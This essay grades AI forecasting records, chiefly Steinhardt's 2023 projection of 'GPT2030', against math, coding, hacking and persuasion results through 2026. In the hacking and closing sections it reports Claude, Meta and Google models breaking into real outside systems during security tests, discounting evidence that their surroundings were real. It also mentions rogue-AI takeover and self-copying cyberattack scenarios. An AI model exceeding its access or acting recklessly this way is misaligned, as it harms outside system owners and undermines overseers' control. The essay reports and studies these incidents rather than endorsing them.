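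The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has the longest public forecasting record. It makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. By its own count, the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). It did well on what companies would build and sell, and worst on investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses came true after their deadline. For example, the report predicted in 2023 that within a year somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which happened later.

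A score of 33 hits out of 69 is hard to judge because the predictions carry no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent if most people had given the events a 20% chance, and poor if the events had looked 80% likely. The forecasters also grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for each verdict.

### Why contests ran low and headlines ran high

In most of these contests, forecasts of benchmark scores were too low. But when Taylor graded public predictions about 2025, most had overestimated progress. One writer had predicted that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement.

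Much of the difference comes from who chooses to make a prediction. In a contest, everyone answers the same question, including people who expect nothing remarkable. On social media, someone who expects an ordinary year has little to post. Suppose 100 researchers guess when AI will reach some milestone, and their median guess, 2028, is right. If only the ten who expect it in 2025 announce a prediction for that year, every public prediction about 2025 will be wrong, even though the researchers as a group were unbiased. Taylor also points out this selection effect.

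Grading predictions only as true or false adds to the contrast. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Taylor correctly marked this false. AI solved one about nine months after the deadline. The median answer in the December 2024 survey of researchers was 28 years too late, but nobody could mark it false in 2025. This kind of grading quickly exposes misses on short deadlines, but a forecast that is far too late can look sensible for years. Grading the predicted date as well as the yes-or-no result would correct for this.

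The two groups were also predicting different things. Developers can train models towards a benchmark on their own, but replacing half of all office jobs requires customers, regulators and managers to agree. Todd found that forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026 had been right. But slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on people paying for the models. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

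Todd attributes his low benchmark forecasts to two mistakes. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so he underestimated early progress on hard tests. And in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. That hedge was reasonable at the time, but it made his forecasts too low on nearly every benchmark. Because many of the misses since 2024 share this cause, a dozen of them are much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than a dozen independent misses would be.

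Forecasters have sometimes expected too much progress, as they did on altered pictures in 2022 and on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an earlier survey, then about six years old, that asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones. Overall, their predictions were "just right". Automatically adding a few points to every forecast would therefore be a mistake. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and he corrects for this by reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". That fits the past 18 months, but a forecaster should check it again before using it for 2030.

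### Whether practice reduces surprise

Steinhardt is the most encouraging case. He was badly surprised in 2022, started writing down distributions and reasons, and was not surprised in 2023. Part of the improvement was wider ranges. For MATH in 2024, he and the XPT's experts had almost the same median, about 80%, but he gave a 5% chance to a score above 97.5%, while the experts gave the same chance to a score above 95%. He attributes the difference mainly to practice at calibration. Todd also reports better forecasts after he corrected his two mistakes in late 2025.

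Other cases are less encouraging. The Hypermind forecasters had seen the same 2022 results as Steinhardt, but their MMLU forecast was still wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Two months later, its own panel's median forecast for hard programming problems was years too late. Cotra had outscored more than 400 people in forecasting 2025 but was still too cautious about 2026.

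Practice seems to help people choose wider ranges and read a trend correctly. There is little sign that it helps them foresee a new training method or a change in the trend's slope, which caused the biggest surprises. Even the first conclusion is tentative, because people who publicly review their own forecasts are unusually careful to begin with. A proper test would be to collect yearly forecasts from several hundred people, give a random half detailed feedback and calibration exercises, and compare the two halves' scores after three years.

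AI may soon make some of this practice unnecessary. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and cost far less than a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars. It is not yet known whether they are as good on less traditional questions, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election. Forecasting AI in 2030 is also difficult because nobody can check the forecast against many similar cases.

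Accuracy over two years doesn't guarantee accuracy over eight. In the XPT, forecasters' short-term scores had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so we can't yet tell from the record whose long-term views to trust. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, their log scores will be −2.4 and −4.6.

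## The 2023 projection checked against December 2026

Steinhardt's projection is also for 2030, but people can already grade much of it. In the table below, "met" means AI systems could do what he projected by December 2026. "On course" means they will probably be able to do it by 2030 at the present pace, and "behind" means they would have to improve faster. "Not checkable" means two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the answer.

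| Claim | Stated chance or range | Evidence in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Metaculus median of 2028 | Two companies' models reached the gold standard in July 2025 | Met |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving theorems | Expected; 50% for one specific contest | The best system solved 9 of 10 unpublished research problems | Met in substance, though nobody has run the contest |
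| Superhuman programming | Expected, no number | AI beat the best human team in a contest; engineers used it to rewrite large programs in days or months | Met for well-specified work |
| Superhuman hacking | Expected, no number | Record numbers of known flaws; break-ins during tests | Met for finding flaws, otherwise not checkable |
| Superhuman recall of facts and search for patterns in text | Expected, no number | Models answer exam questions in more subjects than any one person could | Met for recall; patterns not checkable |
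| Superhuman protein engineering | "Potentially" | The best-known protein models are specialised | Not checkable |
| Runs machine-learning experiments while people direct and evaluate | Expected, no number | Models run experiments and write them up, with errors of judgement | On course |
| Works several human-equivalent days before a reset | "Very rough" guess | Days of work on some software projects | Met for some software, otherwise not checkable |
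| 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times | About 5 to 9 times | On course |
| 125 times human speed at five times the cost | No range | 2.5 times the normal speed at twice the price | Behind |
| Enough compute for 1.8 million years of work | 400,000 to 10 million | Roughly 750,000 | On course |
| 2,500 years of shared learning a day | No range | Enough copies run at once, but "learning" has no agreed measure | Not checkable |
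| Training on unfamiliar kinds of data | "Possibly" | Mostly text, code, images, audio and video, as far as outsiders can tell | Behind |
| Assembles a model Ferrari | 40% | No widely known demonstration | Behind |
| Far more skilled than people at manipulation | Conditional, no number | Equals or beats people in short experiments | Not checkable |

The figure of 750,000 years is based on an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute for the largest models of 2026. A compute-optimal model trained with that much compute would learn from about 66 trillion tokens, and the training overhang is three times that number. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because developers keep the size and training data of their largest models secret.

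Grading a forecast early biases the results in the forecaster's favor, because a claim can be counted as met as soon as it comes true but can't be counted as failed until the end of 2030. Every claim decided so far is therefore a success, as it would be even for a mediocre forecast. The speed forecast could also still turn out wrong, because developers might prefer a larger and slower model in 2030.

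### Olympiad gold

When Steinhardt wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave 2028 as their median year for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An experimental OpenAI model reached the gold standard two years later, in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the test conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools, no internet, and proofs in ordinary language. Google's Gemini also reached the gold standard that month, solving five of the six problems. At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence.

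Steinhardt's date probably came from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). Neither company's model was open-source, so the question stayed open after both results, and its forecasters later expected it to resolve in August 2026. The prediction came true in 2025 if graded by Steinhardt's phrase "AI winning a gold medal", but it would get a later date under the Metaculus question. The difference is only about a year here, and it comes from the open-source requirement rather than from how good AI was at mathematics.

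Many people doubted that the Olympiad mattered much. A commenter on the forum post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argued that a winning model would probably have seen very similar problems in training, and that proving a major theorem without help takes quite different abilities. That was a fair objection to treating the medal as evidence about research, though direct evidence has since appeared.

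### Research theorems

In 2026, AI systems disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

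The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which volunteers completed within a day and all of which the proof passed. The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code had to run without errors, it had to prove that exact statement, and several independent checking programs had to accept the proof.

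People contributed a lot to this result. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s account that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over several months. Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein then began a readable guide with help from three companies' models. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still lacked written proofs for thirteen steps (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

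Other results needed much less guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from 6 October, presents hundreds of results from a model the company had not released. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

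Steinhardt thought mathematics would move quickly because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the work. Both reasons have held up well.

### "Better than most professional mathematicians"

A list of famous successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them and counted 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the original 4,000. Mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, so the low rate doesn't mean the model is worse than they are. Steinhardt's claim was about theorems in general, most of which are much easier.

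The best evidence comes from First Proof, a non-profit that tests AI on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten such problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. Less capable models had failed on all ten in a preliminary test, so these were not the easiest problems available.

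In October, First Proof repeated the test with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. Under the rules in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for a total of $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, a program that calls several companies' models many times and checks their work, solved nine for $1,888. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems.

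First Proof did not give the problems to a comparison group of mathematicians. Still, very few professionals could solve seven research problems in a day when most of the problems were outside their field. The median mathematician would probably do worse than the best of these systems at proving well-posed theorems.

The answers also had consistent weaknesses. In June, referees found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest one. They sometimes said, without justification, that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof from an earlier paper by the problem's author, and several solutions borrowed that paper's phrasing without citing it. In October, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. These faults would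 matter in a journal article, but they don't affect Steinhardt's claim, which concerned only proofs.

Testing his more specific version, the contest with five random theorems from a combinatorics journal, requires a random sample. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from new mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI's models in up to three rounds. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another copy of the model reviewed these and accepted 84%, but human experts did not check them. Some of the counterexamples relied on careless wording, for example by using a single-point graph that the conjecture was surely meant to exclude.

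If the same share of proofs and counterexamples passed the review, the models proved about a third of the conjectures they didn't refute. If a model also proved a third of the journal's theorems, and the median professor in the contest proved one of the five, the model would prove more than the professor 54% of the time. If it proved 70%, as GPT-6 Astra did in First Proof's test, it would beat the professor 97% of the time. Published theorems should be easier than open conjectures, since somebody has already proved them, so 54% is probably an underestimate. Steinhardt's 50% for 2030 now looks too low.

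Running the contest would not be difficult. *LemmaBench* (2026) already takes lemmas, the smaller results that lead up to a theorem, from recent papers and has experts check a sample of the models' proofs. The contest would only need to add a group of mathematicians who attempt the same lemmas under a time limit.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for wording such claims, with blanks for cost, amount of human supervision, field, success rate and quality. Filled in with First Proof's October results, it would read roughly like this: for about $190 a problem and without supervision, a system built on public models can solve 90% of short research problems in a range of fields, but it often explains its solutions badly. This claim is much easier to check than "better than most professional mathematicians".

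Steinhardt's bolder claim, that GPT2030 could automate almost all mathematics research, remains open. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and know of no experiment that would measure it. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) similarly argues that frontier systems already equal or beat experts at raw problem-solving, and that progress now depends partly on the rest of a mathematician's work.

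### Programming

Programming contests followed the same pattern as the Olympiad. qumeric (2022) asked on Metaculus when an AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The crowd forecast November 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, the leading university contest, while the best human team solved 11. Steinhardt had also cited a forecast that AI would reach 80% on the APPS programming benchmark in 2027, and models reached that score earlier.

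Contest problems are short, so large projects are a better test of whether AI is superhuman at programming as a job. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted the old version's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work, with a team's support, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

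No person could work at that pace, so "superhuman coding" is a fair description of the rewrites, but it exaggerates how well AI does a programmer's job as a whole. Rewrites are unusually favourable tasks because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. A programmer who builds something new has to find out what the users want, and the evidence for superhuman performance on that kind of work is weaker.

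### Hacking

Steinhardt expected models to become superhuman hackers partly because they can search huge programs for flaws more patiently than people can. The search has sped up. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Readers of Steinhardt's post objected that defenders could use the same models. They argued that a defender can hope to remove the last flaw from a program, while an attacker can never succeed permanently. Others replied that many owners never install the fixes. So far the evidence better supports the second group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites a review of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Developers had marked 217 as fixed, and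 Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, and at that rate, doubling the number of flaws would double the number exploited.

An attack takes more than finding a flaw. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. These incidents show that models can break into systems that weren't built as tests. They don't show how often such attempts succeed against a well-defended target, or whether a skilled person would have done better, so "superhuman" remains hard to grade.

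### Research and autonomy

Steinhardt predicted that in machine learning, GPT2030 would run experiments, draw graphs and write up results, while students and scientists chose the direction and judged the output. A graduate student would then have resources like those of a professor with several strong students.

This is close to how research already works at the leading companies. In Epoch AI's November test on its own work, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important finding. They also preferred their own output to better human work. People still have to choose the questions for models that work this way and evaluate their answers.

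The prediction could still fail because AI becomes more capable than Steinhardt expected. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, people may no longer be choosing the direction by 2030. Steinhardt's prediction would then have been accurate for the next few years but not for 2030 itself.

His forecast of autonomy was much rougher. In 2023, models got stuck after writing a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and he guessed that GPT2030 would manage several human-equivalent days. Three such days come to about 2.2 million tokens, which Claude Fable 5.1 can write in ten hours. Measured in tokens, then, any model that works usefully overnight meets the claim. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, and at that rate 2.2 million tokens might produce anything from two hours of work to about three working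 days.

Games show more clearly how long a model can keep working. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Cotra thought models were still far from being able to organise a wedding, where unreliable judgement would do real damage.

Kokotajlo predicted, in his comment on Steinhardt's post, that once a model could reliably work for a day on many kinds of task, it would quickly progress to weeks, months and beyond. Another reader doubted this, pointing out that employees report to a manager every few days because their idea of what the manager wants goes out of date, and that a model would have the same problem. Kokotajlo's view implies that the need for check-ins will almost disappear, while the other reader's implies that it will remain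 wherever the goal can change. The results of 2026 fit the other reader's view somewhat better, since the longest unsupervised runs have been games and engineering projects with fixed goals.

### New data and the model Ferrari

Steinhardt expected developers to run short of text and turn to other large collections of data, such as genomes, telescope images and network traffic. EvolutionaryScale did train a specialised model, ESM3, on protein sequences and structures, and the Arc Institute trained another, Evo 2, on DNA. Intern-S1, an open general-purpose model that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025, can read molecular formulas, protein sequences and earthquake signals, but was not among the most capable models.

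Companies usually describe the training data for frontier models only in broad categories such as text, code, images, audio and video. These categories rule out little, since web pages and scientific papers contain protein sequences and pictures of galaxies. No public evidence suggests that raw network traffic or brain scans are an important part of any leading model's training data. Developers relieved the shortage of text mainly by having models generate their own practice problems and solutions, which Steinhardt had also considered.

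Assembling the model Ferrari tests physical skill, which Steinhardt expected to lag behind because robot data is expensive to collect and evolution has given people a head start. It has lagged, as he predicted. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a model called π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. The result was impressive, but small mistakes in tidying, such as a badly placed cushion, do no harm. A kit with hundreds of steps leaves far less room for error, because small mistakes add up.

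The wording has also become less clear since 2023. Some robots now use one model to plan the work and a smaller one to move the arms, and it is debatable whether such a pair counts as "a general-purpose model". A demonstration could still come in the next four years, so the lack of one so far is only weak evidence against Steinhardt's 40%.

### Persuasion

Steinhardt argued that a model could practise on millions of people at once and end up far better than any person at manipulating them. Controlled studies have compared models with people, but the models had not practised on that scale. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). When the model knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those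 facts, it did about as well as a person.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

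These results support part of the argument, because persuasion does improve with training. The 51% gain is far smaller than the "several orders of magnitude" in Steinhardt's comparison with con artists, but he was comparing amounts of practice. A thousand times as much practice need not produce a thousand times the effect, especially when many people have firm opinions. Both studies also used older models and short conversations. A checkable version of his claim would specify how much a model must change people's opinions compared with a trained human, and how long the change must last.

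### Timing, direction and wording

The errors in the projection need different corrections. The forecast of Olympiad gold was right about the event but wrong about the timing. It took 25 months, when the median implied about 60, so progress was 2.4 times as fast as expected. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* projected, at 65% of the scenario's pace as measured by the AI Futures Project. At that pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A planner can correct a timing error by moving the dates and keeping the preparations.

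If a forecast is wrong about which abilities models will gain, people may prepare for the wrong things. Steinhardt pictured a model that learns continuously from its users and from unfamiliar data, but developers have mostly trained models before release, on problems with checkable answers. Someone who had prepared for a model with an intuitive grasp of brain scans would have prepared for the wrong thing. Preparing for one that proves theorems and finds security flaws would have been right, but it needed to happen quickly.

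Readers learn nothing about AI from errors of wording. "Superhuman", "possibly" and "several human-equivalent days" allow almost any verdict, and the Metaculus question could give a different date from the sentence that relied on it. These errors are the easiest to avoid, since the forecaster can fix them when writing the claim.

### What the post left out

Kokotajlo called it conspicuous that the June post left out misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend. He expected GPT2030 to understand its own situation and pursue goals, and asked why it would not be a powerful adversary. Steinhardt took up the subject five months later in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), which described four scenarios, including a takeover by a rogue AI, a cyberattack by a system that copies itself, and an engineered pathogen. The June post's discussion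 of misuse had also left out engineered pathogens.

The security incidents of 2026 show why a forecast should cover how models will behave as well as what they will be able to do. Anthropic judged that its models' behaviour in these incidents was misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. A forecast that models would be good at hacking by 2026 would have been correct, but it would not have helped anyone predict that they would break into the wrong systems.

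People can write checkable predictions about behaviour too:

> On 31 December 2030, the highest-scoring model on public sale will break an explicit limit on its access in fewer than one in 1,000 realistic tests that independent evaluators have not published.

Even if the model never broke a limit during testing, evaluators would need about 3,000 tests to be 95% confident that its true violation rate was below one in 1,000. They would also have to make the tests realistic enough that the model could not tell them from ordinary work.
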